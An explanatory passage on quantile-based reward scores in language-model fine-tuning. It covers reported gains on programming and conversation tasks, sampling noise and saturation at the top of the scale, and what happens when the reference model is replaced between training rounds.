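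For a single reward model, discarding the distances between rewards seems to do little harm compared with discarding more information. Matrenok and colleagues trained policies to solve programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a solution passes. The average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with quantile scores, and to 30.2% with direct preference optimization, which keeps only the order of each pair of rewards. In conversation, quantile scores beat the alternatives by a few points with a Llama model and roughly matched them with a Mistral model.

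### Noise and saturation at the ends of the scale

A developer has to estimate quantile scores from samples, and Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With one reference response, the estimate is either 0 or 1. With 20, it moves in steps of 0.05. A response that beats 99% of the reference model's output has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of beating all 20 samples, and a response that beats 95% has a 36% chance. If both beat all 20, they both get a score of 1, and the estimate can't distinguish them.

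Sampling error in the estimated quantiles matters little for a group's average over many prompts. Each estimate is correct on average, so the errors cancel, and even one reference response per prompt gives a usable win rate. With 1,000 prompts, the win rate's standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. The lowest score for each response is more sensitive to sampling error because unlucky samples pull it down. When every model gives a response the top score, the minimum also can't show which model is least satisfied. Logarithms fail when a response scores below all the samples, because its estimated quantile is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

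When the reference model had written the training responses, performance rose steadily with the number of reference responses, but when a stronger model had written them, one to three reference responses were nearly enough, because most of the training responses scored above almost everything the reference model produced. Training on one reward model only requires knowing that a response is near the top. A max-min rule depends on which of two groups is further from the top, and quantile scores are least informative in that range. The best of 64 responses has an average quantile score of 64/65, or 0.985, so if a policy does this well for every group, the groups' scores differ by at most a few hundredths of a point.

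A developer could restore the differences by replacing the reference model with the newly trained policy. Matrenok and colleagues note that the Llama 3 models were trained in several such rounds. But each replacement resets every group's average quantile score to 0.5. If one round took group 1 to 0.9 and group 2 to 0.6, the next would start by treating them as equally well off.
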